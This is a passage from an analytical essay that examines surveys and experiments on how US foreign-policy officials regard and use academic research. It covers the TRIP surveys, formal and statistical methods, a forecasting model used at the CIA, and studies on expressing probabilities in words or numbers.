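Still, the confidence figures support Kruzel's view. If statistical support persuaded officials, they should trust the democratic peace more than theories with less of it. Of those who knew it, 63% were at least somewhat confident in it, compared with 86% for mutual assured destruction and 85% for population-centric counterinsurgency. Researchers can hardly test mutual assured destruction statistically because so few pairs of countries have ever been able to destroy each other. More officials had read about the democratic peace in opinion pieces (67%) than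 in scholarly works (42%), which also supports Kruzel's view. Fewer (37%) had read about it in the national security strategies of 1994 and 2002, by which time the government had already adopted the theory.

Kruzel may draw too sharp a contrast between simplicity and statistical strength. "Democracies don't fight each other" can be stated so simply because the data contain so few plausible exceptions. If scholars had found that pairs of democracies fight 20% less often than other pairs, the claim would have needed a number and several qualifications, and it would have worked poorly in a speech. Officials may therefore depend on the statistics even if they never look at them.

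Democratic peace theory was also less well known than its reputation suggests. Although nearly half of the respondents had trained in the field, 44% of these senior officials did not recognise the theory's name. One respondent gave "democratic peace" as an example of useless research. Another praised *Electing to Fight*, in which Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder argue that countries becoming democratic are especially prone to war.

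### Thomas Schelling and Bruce Bueno de Mesquita

The survey asked respondents to name up to four international relations scholars whose work had most influenced American foreign policy in the previous 20 years. About 120 people did so. Joseph Nye, who coined the term "soft power", received 55 mentions, followed by Huntington with 47, Henry Kissinger with 41, Francis Fukuyama with 18 and Zbigniew Brzezinski with 15. Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis tied for sixth with ten each, and Bueno de Mesquita had one.

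Schelling's position is surprising because he won a Nobel prize in economics for his work in game theory, and officials had rated formal models last of eight methods. Six of the open answers about useful research mention him, but at least six of those about useless research dismiss formal models, game theory or "rational choice", the assumption behind most formal models that people consistently pursue their goals. One respondent called rational choice research "irrelevant if not nonsensical". Another dismissed large amounts of the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, and a third dismissed almost every article in the *American Political Science Review*. The survey had named these two journals as places to read Bueno de Mesquita.

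Some of the tension may come from combining different officials' answers. Avey and Desch published the two sets of answers as separate lists, so readers can't tell whether any one official both admired Schelling and dismissed game theory. Only two of the six officials who mentioned Schelling brought up game theory or strategic games. The other four credited him with work on arms control or deterrence, or just gave his name.

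One explanation for Schelling's standing is that he wrote in prose with simple examples. In his best-known example, two people have to meet in New York on a certain day but can't communicate to choose a place. Many people say they would go to Grand Central Station. Schelling used this to argue that people can coordinate on whatever stands out to both of them, and a reader can follow it without equations. But Bueno de Mesquita wrote for general readers too. About half of the 45 people who knew his approach had read him in *Foreign Affairs*, yet he was not on the list of influential scholars, so readable prose probably helps but doesn't seem to be enough.

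Schelling's fame must account for some of the difference, since he won the Nobel prize in 2005. The questionnaire does not explain it. If seeing a name in the survey had influenced respondents, Bueno de Mesquita should have gained more, because his name appeared in a question that every respondent was meant to answer, while Schelling's appeared only in one answer option about mutual assured destruction.

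Government service looks more important, since all of the top five had held government posts. Kissinger and Brzezinski had both been national security adviser, and respondents may have been thinking of the two men's actions in office as much as their writing. Schelling had worked on the Marshall Plan and later advised the government on nuclear strategy. However, Waltz made the top ten without a comparable career in policy, and Bueno de Mesquita had been a government consultant for years.

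The explanation that best fits these two men is that Schelling's ideas can be used without their mathematics and Bueno de Mesquita's mostly can't. Schelling argued, for example, that a threat can become more credible if the side making it gives up the option of backing down. An official can use or misuse that idea in a meeting without having seen a payoff table. Without the calculations, expected utility comes down to the claim that leaders weigh costs and benefits, and few officials would credit a professor with telling them so. Bueno de Mesquita added a way to turn estimates about particular leaders into a forecast, but someone has to run the model to produce it. The two scholars also differed in many other ways, so comparing them can't show that this difference was the cause.

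### A forecasting model inside the CIA

The CIA did use the model. In 1981 Bueno de Mesquita and two other political scientists, Jacek Kugler and A. F. K. Organski, founded a company called Policon to sell forecasts, according to Ray and Russett. Stanley Feder, a CIA political analyst, described the agency's experience with the model in its classified internal journal. The CIA later declassified his article, and a 1995 collection reprinted it. *Judging Judgment* (2010) also includes many of Feder's findings, but Bueno de Mesquita wrote it to defend his record, so he may have quoted them selectively.

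The model starts from what country experts know. They list the people and groups with a stake in a decision. For each one they estimate a position on a numerical scale, its potential influence, and its salience, meaning how high a priority the issue is. (Bueno de Mesquita added a fourth number, for willingness to compromise, in 2009.)

One declassified question was what the Philippines would do about American military bases. The numbers below are invented, and the method is much cruder than his. On the scale used here, 0 means closing every base and 100 means keeping them all.

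| Player | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight (influence × salience) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| President | 70 | 50 | 0.6 | 30 |
| Army | 90 | 40 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Nationalist senators | 10 | 30 | 1.0 | 30 |

The weighted average position is (70 × 30 + 90 × 20 + 10 × 30) / 80, or 52.5. Weighting by influence alone would give about 62. The senators have the least influence but care most about the bases, which pulls the forecast towards closure. Bueno de Mesquita's model goes beyond such an average by simulating rounds of bargaining. Players choose what to do based on how they expect the others to respond, and their positions can change between rounds.

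Analysts could then change an input and see how the forecast changed. Feder also used the results to judge whether a government was in danger. In a parliamentary system, a prime minister was vulnerable if the predicted outcome lay far from the prime minister's position, and Feder says the agency foresaw the fall of several governments this way. Other questions included how fully France would join the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme, and whether a dispute over wage indexing could bring down the Italian government.

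Feder compared the model's forecasts with those of the experts who had supplied its inputs. Both got the direction right about 90% of the time. The model made a precisely correct forecast, which Feder called a bull's eye, in about 60% of cases, twice as often as the experts. In the cases he examined where the two disagreed, the model was right. Bueno de Mesquita (2011) writes in *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis* that Feder tested one such model more than 1,200 times at the CIA. In a 2007 profile published by the Hoover Institution, where Bueno de Mesquita was a senior fellow, Feder instead refers to "scores of issues", with forecasts made before the events. The figures may differ because analysts could run the model many times on one issue.

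Kesten Green, who studies forecasting, concluded from Feder's results that the model and the experts had done equally well, which is true of the 90% figure. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had left out the difference in precision. That is a good answer if Feder judged bull's eyes consistently. Whether he did is hard to check, because it depends on how close a forecast had to come to count as one and who decided.

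The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for showing how badly experts predict political events, found Bueno de Mesquita's record impressive and praised him for tracking his accuracy at all. But he objected that a high hit rate means little if most of the questions were easy, or if a forecaster predicts an event so often that some of the predictions must come true. He also pointed out that individual experts are easy to beat, often just by averaging their opinions. The gain at the CIA might therefore have come from combining many estimates systematically, with game theory adding little.

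In response, Bueno de Mesquita used data from 1980 to predict how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year up to 2008. He compared these predictions with a forecast of no change, which did better for most of the 1980s. His model did better from about 1990. He used no data from after 1980, but he had introduced the model in 2009, when he knew how the Cold War had ended. The test also does not show whether the model beats an average of experts' opinions. By his own account, his model did well in a 1994 comparison of models on European Union decisions, but rival models beat it in a larger comparison in 2006.

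The evidence that the CIA's analysts got better forecasts from the model is fairly good, but the evidence that game theory made the difference is weaker. Either way, the model relied on area experts for every number that went into it, so it did not replace area expertise, the kind of research that officials rated highest.

Even so, the model did not become a routine part of the analysts' work. Feder blamed the agency's culture, in which analysts wrote reports and people who used models were called "methodologists". Bueno de Mesquita told his profiler that the people who make government appointments had not trained in this kind of work and felt more comfortable with others who hadn't. Both men had reason to prefer explanations that did not blame the model. One respondent to the 2011 survey gave a different reason, listing as useless any research that tries to predict the behaviour of "governmental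 and foreign policy actors in the aggregate".

The survey was poorly suited to detecting this kind of use. Avey and Desch had included the director and a few deputies from the CIA, and hardly any respondents from any agency were mainly analysts. They also asked about "expected utility", while Feder's article used the name Policon for the model. A senior official could have read a forecast in an intelligence report with no reason to connect it to either name or to Bueno de Mesquita. A few top officials certainly knew him, including Condoleezza Rice, then secretary of state, who was a co-author of one of his books.

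Feder's figures measure how often the forecasts were right and don't include any decision that an official changed because of one. The Hoover profile hints at such a case, a nuclear agreement with North Korea that resembled what the model had suggested, but negotiators could easily have agreed to trade disarmament for aid without the model.

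## The 2017 and 2022 surveys of security, trade and development officials

TRIP's *Policymaker Report 2011* covered only national security decisions, and critics of the survey mostly wanted a wider sample. In November 2017, Avey, Desch and TRIP surveyed officials again and also contacted people who had worked on trade and international development (mainly foreign aid). They repeated the question about methods and added one about what stops officials from using academic work.

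### Who answered in 2017

TRIP used a federal directory to find people who had worked at the level of assistant director or above in one of several dozen executive offices under Bill Clinton, George W. Bush or Barack Obama. Robert Gates, the former defense secretary, signed the letters to security officials, and Robert Zoellick, a former trade representative and World Bank president, signed those to trade and development officials. By late January 2018, 625 people had replied. TRIP's summary includes neither the number of letters sent nor a response rate.

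The respondents were less senior than those in the 2011 survey. Of those who gave their rank, about 29% had held a post that requires Senate confirmation, compared with 44% in 2011. About a quarter were women, up from 15%.

The respondents weren't younger, though, even though the researchers had tried to include a younger and more diverse group, according to a Center for Political Studies notice for a 2018 talk. Their average age was about 60, compared with 59 in 2011, using the middle of each five-year age band. Since six years had passed, the typical respondent was born about five years later than in the first survey, which probably means only slightly more exposure to mathematical social science at university.

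### How they rated ten methods

TRIP dropped operations research from the list of methods and added survey research, experiments and interpretivist analysis, which studies how people understand their own actions and the world around them. The averages in the table use the same scoring as before, from 3 for "very useful" to 0 for "not useful at all". A dash means the method was not on that year's list.

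| Method | Very useful, 2017 | At least somewhat useful, 2017 | At least somewhat useful, 2011 | Average, 2017 | Average, 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy analysis | 64% | 96% | 93% | 2.59 | 2.47 |
| Contemporary case studies | 53% | 95% | 97% | 2.47 | 2.57 |
| Area studies (2017: "Area Studies/Ethnography") | 48% | 85% | 97% | 2.31 | 2.63 |
| Historical case studies | 40% | 89% | 96% | 2.29 | 2.50 |
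| Survey research | 38% | 89% | – | 2.25 | – |
| Quantitative analysis | 36% | 84% | 71% | 2.17 | 1.81 |
| Theoretical analysis | 7% | 53% | 55% | 1.52 | 1.53 |
| Formal models | 10% | 49% | 40% | 1.48 | 1.31 |
| Interpretivist analysis | 10% | 51% | – | 1.46 | – |
| Experiments | 11% | 48% | – | 1.45 | – |

Ratings of quantitative analysis improved the most. The share of officials who called it very useful doubled, from 18% to 36%. The share who found it at least somewhat useful (84%) was almost the same as for area studies (85%), though the two were 26 points apart in 2011.

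Ratings of formal models also improved, but about half of the officials still put them in the bottom two categories. Formal models are no longer alone at the bottom, since theoretical analysis, interpretivist analysis and experiments all have averages within 0.05 of theirs. TRIP did not publish the number of people who rated each method, but between 530 and 562 people answered the nearby questions for which it gives counts. With that many answers, the usual margin of error on each average would be about 0.07, so the order of the bottom four means very little.

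These four methods have little in common. Interpretivist analysis uses hardly any mathematics, and many of the scholars who practise it are hostile to formal models. Experiments produce numbers but don't need a mathematical theory. If officials had objected only to mathematics, they should have rated interpretivist work higher than they did. They might have rated all four methods low because they seemed remote from decisions, or they might not have known what some of the terms meant, especially "interpretivist", which few people use outside universities.

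The low rating for experiments is also surprising because the sample included development officials. O'Harrow and Tierney had reported growing demand for experimental work in their Good Authority article, based on their experience of development research, so including these officials should have raised the rating. But there may have been too few of them to make much difference. If they were a fifth of the sample, as in 2022, and all of them found experiments at least somewhat useful, only about 34% of the other officials would have had to agree to produce the overall figure of 48%.

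The share of officials who called area studies a very useful method fell 18 points between the surveys, from 66% to 48%, and the addition of "ethnography" to the method's name explains only part of the drop. TRIP also asked about area studies as an academic discipline, without adding "ethnography" to the name, and the share who called the discipline very useful fell 12 points, from 69% to 57%. If officials treat the two questions alike, the new wording accounts for about six of the 18 points.

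### Too abstract, not too quantitative

TRIP asked how significant seven possible obstacles were for the respondents' colleagues in government.

| Obstacle to using academic knowledge | Very significant | At least somewhat significant | Not significant at all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not enough time to follow it | 56% | 89% | 2% |
| Too abstract | 45% | 87% | 3% |
| Not timely | 35% | 80% | 5% |
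| Too focused on internal debates | 25% | 59% | 10% |
| Too much jargon | 17% | 53% | 17% |
| Not readily available | 14% | 49% | 23% |
| Too quantitative | 11% | 33% | 30% |

"Too quantitative" ranked last among the obstacles to using academic research. Four times as many officials said abstraction was a very significant obstacle as said the same of quantitative work, and 30% said the amount of quantitative work was no obstacle at all.

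In the 2017 survey, most officials found quantitative research useful, and few thought that academics did too much of it. For quantitative research, these results disprove the common claim that the surveys show officials distrust numbers or social science methods in general. For example, a 2023 post on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, states that surveys of policymakers demonstrate "their deep distrust of social science methods".

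The post's more careful argument is that many foreign policy officials reject systematic method altogether and rely on instinct and experience, so their hostility is not really about quantitative versus qualitative work. Some very senior people do talk that way. *ISA2023 Roundtable Summary* (Scherer 2023) quotes Victoria Nuland, then the third-ranking official at the State Department, saying that diplomacy "is not a science". Barbara Bodine, a former ambassador, thought it almost impossible to quantify what diplomats do and dangerous to try.

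Nuland and Bodine were both career diplomats, and the State Department may be unusual. According to the Duck of Minerva post, evidence-based methods matter more in international development, the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department than at State or the National Security Council. Bodine was also talking about measuring diplomats' own work, and an ambassador who considers that impossible could still want good statistics on whether sanctions succeed.

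The results on obstacles are less encouraging for people who build formal models. Apart from their own lack of time, officials complained most often that research was too abstract. TRIP did not ask which kinds of research they had in mind, but an official who disliked a model of two imaginary states choosing between two options would probably make that complaint, because such a model contains no data. Officials also gave formal models and theoretical analysis almost the same rating, and both are usually more abstract than a case study or a regression. The most likely reading is that formal models really are too abstract for officials, while statistics had a worse reputation among scholars of this subject than it deserved.

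### Whether views changed or only the sample did

Quantitative analysis rose by 13 points between the surveys, and formal models rose by nine. The surveys did not follow the same people, and the second added two policy fields, so these increases don't show that anyone changed their mind.

The researchers found that national security officials differed in important ways from trade and development officials, and they suggest that the nature of the policy areas explains the differences. This is plausible, because trade officials work with prices and tariffs, which governments record in detail, and development agencies run many similar projects and can compare the results. A security official may deal with two or three serious crises in a career, each with a different adversary who hides information. Security therefore offers less data for statistical analysis, though this explanation applies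 less clearly to formal models, which need no data.

TRIP's published totals combine the three fields, but arithmetic shows how much of the change since 2011 could come from adding trade and development officials. If security officials gave the same answers in 2017 as in 2011, 40% of them found formal models at least somewhat useful and 71% said the same of quantitative analysis. The table gives the share of trade and development officials who would then have had to find each method at least somewhat useful to produce the 2017 totals.

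| Security officials as a share of the sample | Others who find formal models useful | Others who find quantitative analysis useful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One third | 53% | 90% |
| One half | 57% | 97% |
| Two thirds | 66% | More than 100% |

If security officials made up half of the sample, as they did in 2022, and were as sceptical of formal models as before, the figure for trade and development officials would need to be 57% to account for the whole rise. That is plausible, so the rise could come entirely from adding these officials to the sample.

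The rise for quantitative analysis is much harder to explain this way. If half the sample worked in security and security officials' views had not changed since 2011, 97% of the other officials would have to find it at least somewhat useful. No method got 97% from the whole sample, and even policy analysis, which is close to a description of the officials' own work, got 96%. If two thirds of the sample worked in security, the required share would exceed 100%. So the security officials of 2017 probably thought better of quantitative research than those of 2011, unless they were a small part of the sample.

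The respondents to the two surveys may have differed in experience. The second survey left out officials who had served only under George H. W. Bush and added officials who had served under Obama. It also included officials of lower rank than the first survey had. In 2011 there was weak evidence that higher-ranking officials rated formal models lower, so a less senior sample might have raised the models' average rating without any change of opinion. The letter from Gates might also have attracted different people than the one Brent Scowcroft signed in 2011, because Gates was known for paying university social scientists to work on defence problems.

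The share of respondents who called economics very useful fell from 64% to 47% in 2017, though it should have risen if the new trade officials had made the sample more economically minded. Another 47% called economics somewhat useful, and nobody chose "not useful at all". The share who called history very useful fell from 70% to 40%, and political science fell from 33% to 25%. The 2017 respondents evidently gave the top answer less often for several disciplines, which makes the doubling for quantitative analysis more impressive and harder to explain as greater generosity to everything academic.

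Officials' opinion of quantitative research probably did improve modestly. There is no good evidence that their opinion of formal models improved, and for a question about national security, the 2011 figure of 40% is probably a better guide than the 2017 figure of 49%.

### What officials did with research

In 2017, 54% of respondents said they related the arguments and evidence of social science to their work at least a few times a week, and 3% said they never did. In 2011, about 45% said they related arguments to their work that often, and 27% said the same of evidence. Some of the increase must come from the change in the question, because the 2011 survey asked about arguments and evidence separately, and anyone who used only one of them would look like a more frequent user in 2017.

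Background use remained the most common kind, at 68%, almost the same as in 2011. The share who said that research applied directly to specific parts of their work rose from about 12% (about two dozen people) in 2011 to 24% (125 people), and the share giving the "common language" answer fell by about as much. Development officials may account for much of the increase in direct use, because a study of whether a vaccination programme worked can settle whether to pay for another one, while studies of deterrence rarely settle anything so definite.

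TRIP also asked when it is important to seek out academic research. Getting an outside perspective ranked first, with 52% calling it very important, followed by help with a novel policy problem (47%), technical expertise (40%), external support for a policy (33%) and evaluating a policy's impact (26%). It is a little odd that evaluation came last, since quantitative research is best at measuring impact, and Weiss's conditions for direct use are easiest to meet there. Perhaps agencies evaluate policies themselves or hire contractors to do it.

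80% of the officials said it was at least somewhat important to look for research that would back a policy. Most of them evidently saw nothing wrong with using research this way, whether or not they had done so themselves.

Scholarly journals are a poor place to look for influence because officials rated policy journals and think tank reports as more important to their jobs. While 65% of officials called scholarly journal articles at least somewhat important and 49% said so of academic books, 90% did for policy journals and 95% for think tank reports. Think tank reports were very important to 42% of officials, compared with 19% for journal articles and 7% for academic books. More officials gave that rating to newspapers and magazines (63%) and classified reports (70%) than to any academic source, and similar sources had also ranked ahead in 2011.

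Something like this must be true for the trickle-down position to hold, but officials can receive think tank reports that contain no technical research. TRIP did not ask where the ideas in the reports came from.

About a third of the 559 people who answered visited new media or blogs by international relations scholars at least a few times a week, and 19% never did. Fewer than a quarter followed any scholar on social media.

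The survey also repeated part of the question about theories. Nearly everyone still knew mutual assured destruction (99%) and the clash of civilizations (92%). Familiarity with the democratic peace rose from 56% to 68%, although many of the new respondents had no professional reason to think about war. The survey added the nuclear taboo, which 55% knew. This is the argument that a moral norm, as well as fear of retaliation, has kept states from using nuclear weapons since 1945. TRIP dropped Bueno de Mesquita's expected utility approach from the list.

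### The consensus experiment

Most of the questions in these surveys are about what officials think of research. In one part of the 2017 survey, TRIP tried to measure whether hearing about expert opinion would change their views. It asked respondents whether they would be more likely to support a policy, less likely, or neither if they learned that a certain percentage of international relations experts had concluded it would benefit the United States. TRIP randomly assigned each respondent a figure of 52%, 74% or 93%.

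| Share of experts said to favour the policy | More likely to support it | No influence | Less likely to support it | Respondents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52% | 27% | 73% | 0% | 186 |
| 74% | 56% | 44% | 0% | 180 |
| 93% | 77% | 23% | 1% | 190 |

The margin of error on each of the "more likely" figures is six or seven points, so the differences are far too large to be due to chance. The mix of respondents made it hard to compare 2017 with 2011, but it can't explain the differences between these groups, because random assignment made trade officials, generals and enthusiasts for social science about equally likely to end up in each one.

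Only one respondent in 556 said that expert support would make them less likely to back a policy. The answers gave no sign that many officials resented academics telling them what to do, though officials who did may not have said so.

The question's wording may explain why 27% would be swayed by a figure of 52%, even though TRIP describes that figure as scholars being split. Respondents learned that 52% of experts had concluded that the policy was beneficial, but not what the other 48% thought. Some of the 48% might have had no opinion, so the experts with a view could have been heavily in favour.

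The experiment's main weakness is that the policy had no content. Officials had no earlier opinion of it, no party that supported it, and no budget or ally to worry about, as they would with a real policy. They were also predicting their own reaction, and officials can more easily say that 93% of experts would sway them than change their minds on a question where they have fought for the other side. The percentages are therefore probably too high as estimates of what would happen in office. The increase across the three groups is more believable, because a wish to seem open-minded should have affected all of them.

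TRIP did not tell respondents how the experts had reached their conclusion, which could have come from statistics, game theory or years of living in the region. Most officials in the top group were still willing to give weight to the result. Officials who rate formal models as "not very useful" might therefore still accept a conclusion that came from one, if they heard that nearly all experts agreed with it. A single model whose conclusions other scholars dispute would not have this advantage.

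In a further experiment, the researchers estimated how useful officials find different kinds of research output. The survey as a whole covered outputs such as books, blog posts, opinion pieces, policy briefs, think tank reports and social media commentary, and the researchers concluded that officials find a range of them useful. This fits with the ratings of information sources, where a substantial minority favoured even the less popular formats. The content of research also matters. In a more recent experiment, reported in *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026), a programme's effect size, context and feasibility influenced policymakers' recommendations most.

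### The 2022 survey

TRIP's third survey ran from November 2022 to January 2023 and covered people who had served under George W. Bush, Obama or Trump. The researchers contacted 3,579 people, and 291 answered at least one question (Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues, *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report*, 2023). The response rate was 8%, about a third of the rate in 2011. About half of the respondents had worked in security, 30% in trade and 20% in development.

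The public report includes no question about research methods, so it doesn't show whether quantitative analysis kept its gains after 2017 or whether officials' views of formal models changed.

In response to one survey question, officials chose up to three main sources of information on international affairs. Internet news came first with 48%, followed by printed newspapers (43%), the respondent's professional network (36%) and magazines (31%). Academic articles or books came seventh with 20%, one vote behind television.

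This 20% is not directly comparable with the 65% who called journal articles important in 2017, because officials could then call every source important, while in 2022 they could choose only up to three of 15. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that they had stopped reading journal articles. Nearly everyone used all three choices, so an option that people picked at random would have got about 20%. The 2022 question was also about following world events, and a journal that takes two years to publish an article is not much use for that. Given both points, the academic share is quite respectable.

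The answers about careers suggest a more direct route for academic ideas into government. Outside their main government appointment, 38% of the respondents had held a position at a university or college, and 29% had held one at a think tank or private foundation. Avey and colleagues did not ask when respondents held these positions or what the work involved, so a retired ambassador who teaches one seminar a year counts the same as an economist who left a professorship to join the Treasury. Only the economist is likely to have brought recent research into government. Among the 217 respondents who gave their education, 17% had a doctorate, down from 26% of the respondents in 2011.

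In 2022, about 1% of officials wanted scholars to stay out of policymaking, compared with 2% in 2017 and 5% in 2011. Support for scholars as formal participants in policymaking fell from 46% in 2017 to 30% in 2022, while support for their creating new knowledge rose slightly to 89%. Because the response rate was so low, the fall might only reflect a difference in who answered.

The researchers asked officials for the probability, on a scale from 0 to 100, of war between the United States and China in the next decade. The question drew 243 answers, almost as many as an earlier one about which region mattered most (246), and 63% were at least somewhat confident in their answer. Officials who thought it absurd to quantify foreign policy could have skipped the question, but hardly any did. This is incidental evidence against a deep aversion to quantification, though officials who will estimate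 a probability may still distrust statistical models.

Respondents also chose the three most important foreign policy issues facing the country. The rising power of China came first by a wide margin, chosen by 74% of respondents. Artificial intelligence was not among the 12 named options, and 34% chose the most closely related option, cybersecurity.

### Surveys outside the United States

Researchers have also surveyed policymakers in other countries, but the most similar surveys differ in their respondents and questions. On Think Tanks' *What do policymakers want?* discusses the 2011 American survey and other studies of policymakers' views, including one from Australia. Another survey, which the World Economic Forum (2015) described in an article on development research, covered about 500 people from government, voluntary organisations, business and the media, among others, in Latin America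 and South Asia between 2009 and 2011. Respondents put policy briefs near the bottom when rating how useful different kinds of information exchange were in supporting policy.

This contrasts with American officials' enthusiasm for think tank reports, which are similar to briefs. However, many respondents to the Latin American and South Asian survey were not officials, and they were comparing briefs with other ways of exchanging information. The article recommends taking the brief to a meeting and giving the advice in person. American officials might well agree, since 87% of them wanted scholars as informal advisers in both 2011 and 2017.

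### Since the last survey

None of the three surveys selected officials because they had served under Joe Biden or in Trump's second term, although some career civil servants in the 2022 sample presumably went on to work in one or both administrations. Officials' ties with universities and think tanks have changed considerably since the surveys, at least at the Defense Department.

The Stimson Center's *The Future of Social Science & National Security* places the department's Minerva programme among efforts to use social scientists' expertise for national security that go back at least to the First World War. The programme began in 2008, when Gates was defense secretary. In March 2025 the department announced that it was scrapping its social science research portfolio, including Minerva, and ending 91 studies. That July it suspended its officials' participation in events run by think tanks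 and other research organisations.

Officials can still read a think tank's report without attending its events, so the suspension may not have affected the most popular route in the 2017 survey. It is more likely to have affected conversation, since conferences are one of the places where professional networks form. More than a third of the officials surveyed in 2022 named their professional network as a main source of information, nearly twice as many as named academic books and articles.

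## Studies that showed officials research, numbers or stories and measured the response

An official who rates "formal models" as not very useful is responding only to the term. They may be remembering a bad seminar from decades ago, and might respond quite differently to an actual model relevant to their current work. Some researchers have avoided this problem by giving officials real studies, probability estimates or emails about AI and recording what they did with them, though none of this material included a formal model.

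### Officials' ratings of real studies

The best-known early study of this kind is *Truth Tests and Utility Tests*, which Carol Weiss published with Michael Bucuvalas in 1980. Later writers adopted Weiss's distinctions between kinds of research use. For this study, she and Bucuvalas interviewed 155 decision-makers in federal, state and local mental health agencies. Each read summaries of two real studies from a pool of 50, rated them on a long list of characteristics, and said how useful they would be.

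The characteristics fell into five groups: how relevant the topic was to the official's job, the technical quality of the research, whether the results matched what the official expected, whether they pointed to something the official could do, and whether they challenged current policy. Officials tended to call a study more useful when it scored higher on any of the five.

Weiss and Bucuvalas concluded that officials judge relevant research by whether they believe it (the truth test) and whether it helps them (the utility test). A study can pass the truth test by using sound methods or by agreeing with what the official already knows. It can pass the utility test by offering a practical step or by making the official rethink existing policy.

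The two ways of passing each test partly substitute for each other, so the quality of a study matters most when its findings are unwelcome or surprising. Suppose a study finds that patients discharged early do worse than those who stay in hospital. An official who has seen this happen will probably accept the result without asking much about the sample, but one who has spent ten years promoting early discharge will want to know how the researchers chose the patients and whom they left out.

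Weiss and Bucuvalas found that officials gave positive ratings to work that challenged policy. This could be consistent with Peter Dombrowski's view that officials mostly want research supporting positions they already hold, though the two seem to conflict. An official's own position may differ from their agency's policy, so a study could criticise the policy and still support what the official believes.

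Officials would find it hard to apply the truth test to a formal model, because most can't check a proof and a model of imaginary states has no sample to inspect. They would have to rely on whether the model agrees with what they already think, or on the word of someone they trust. If so, a model with a surprising conclusion, which is often the reason for building one, would be the least likely to pass. This is an extrapolation from mental health research of the 1970s, but it fits the 2017 complaint that academic work is too abstract. The weight that policymakers gave to feasibility in the 2026 experiment by Spohn and colleagues fits the practical half of the utility test.

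Weiss and Weiss (1981), in *Social scientists and decision makers look at the usefulness of mental health research*, compared how decision-makers and 100 social scientists evaluated research. The social scientists expected the two groups to differ, but both evaluated research in much the same ways.

Officials rated how useful a study would be, but nobody checked whether they later used it. An official who liked a study's conclusion may also have rated its methods more highly, which would make quality look more important than it was. Random assignment deals with this bias.

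### Probabilities in words and in numbers

American intelligence agencies mostly describe uncertainty in words such as "likely". In 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone percentages for this purpose. A common justification is that a decision-maker who reads "65 percent" will think the analysts know more than they do and act too readily. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this claim on 407 students at two advanced military education programmes, the National War College and Air University.

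The participants were working officials in mid-career. About 62% were American officers at the rank of lieutenant colonel or colonel (or the naval equivalent), 13% were foreign officers, and 25% were civilians from agencies including the State Department and the intelligence agencies. More than 95% of those invited took part, compared with about a quarter in the 2011 survey and 8% in 2022, so non-response is unlikely to have skewed the results much.

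In the main experiment, 208 National War College students read three fictional scenarios: a hostage rescue, a drone strike, and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Friedman and his co-authors randomly assigned each student to read the chances in words or in numbers, and varied whether the odds looked poor, middling or good. Students then rated their support for the action, and for waiting to gather more information, on seven-point scales.

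The table gives the change in support among these officials when numbers replaced words.

| Scenario | Poor odds | Middling odds | Good odds | All versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hostage rescue | −0.44 | −0.92 | −0.19 | −0.32 |
| Drone strike | +0.13 | −0.55 | +0.16 | −0.08 |
| Aid to local forces | +0.23 | +0.19 | −0.36 | +0.09 |
| All scenarios | −0.10 | −0.39 | −0.04 | −0.10 |

Only the −0.92 for the hostage rescue with middling odds is statistically significant (p = 0.03). With nine combinations of scenario and odds, one such result could easily be a false positive.

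Numbers made officials more cautious about the middling hostage rescue, and a second sample makes chance an unlikely explanation. Another 199 officials, at Air University, read only that scenario. Their average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, a fall of 0.81, close to the first result. Support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

It is much less clear whether numbers make officials more cautious in general. Across all the scenarios in the main sample, the effect was −0.10 (p = 0.49), which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to +0.2. Friedman and colleagues conclude that decision-makers who receive numbers are less willing to support risky actions, but that conclusion relies heavily on 1,458 members of the public recruited online, whose support fell by 0.45 on average. The safer conclusion about officials is that numbers didn't make them noticeably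 more willing to act, which is enough to count against the illusion of rigour.

Numbers may have reduced support for the raid because some officials multiplied them. In the middling version, there was a 65% chance that the hostages were at the compound and, if they were, an 80% chance of getting them out alive. Together these give a 52% chance of success, and if the raid failed, the captors would almost certainly kill the hostages. The words "likely" and "very likely" sound much better than 52%, and officials could not multiply them.

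The conversion from words to numbers may also have changed the message. The worded version described civilian casualties as "unlikely", and the numerical version put the chance at 35%. An earlier review that Friedman and colleagues cite found that people typically take "unlikely" to mean about 16%. If the officials did too, those who saw numbers saw about twice the risk to civilians that the others understood, and their caution would be weak evidence about the effect of using numbers. But the worded version included a scale showing where each term stood among seven, which should have reduced the problem without removing it.

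Friedman and colleagues say the cause might be that officials weighed the risks more carefully or that they were reluctant to base a decision on numbers. Confusion is an unlikely cause, since people who saw numbers were slightly, though not significantly, more confident in their decisions.

Both versions of the hostage scenario also warned that the analysts' judgments were subjective and rested on incomplete information. That warning could have prevented an illusion of rigour. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) separates the probability that a judgment is true from the confidence analysts have in reaching it. An estimate of 65% can come from three good informants or from a guess, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone. A model's output presented without such a warning might get a different reaction from the one in this experiment.

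### Overconfidence and a two-minute lesson

The same researchers also asked officials to estimate probabilities themselves. The 208 War College students answered 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or the seven verbal terms. The researchers graded the answers with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false. An answer of 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, so lower scores are better.

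Officials who used percentages scored 14% worse on average than those who used words. The gap shrank to 6% or 8% when the researchers converted the words to numbers in other ways, and there was no significant gap among the better-scoring half of respondents. People using percentages gave extreme answers more often, which accounted for their worse scores.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) extended this to 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, who made 63,130 such judgments at four military colleges between 2015 and 2023. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. They were overconfident in both directions, but more prone to believe false statements than to reject true ones.

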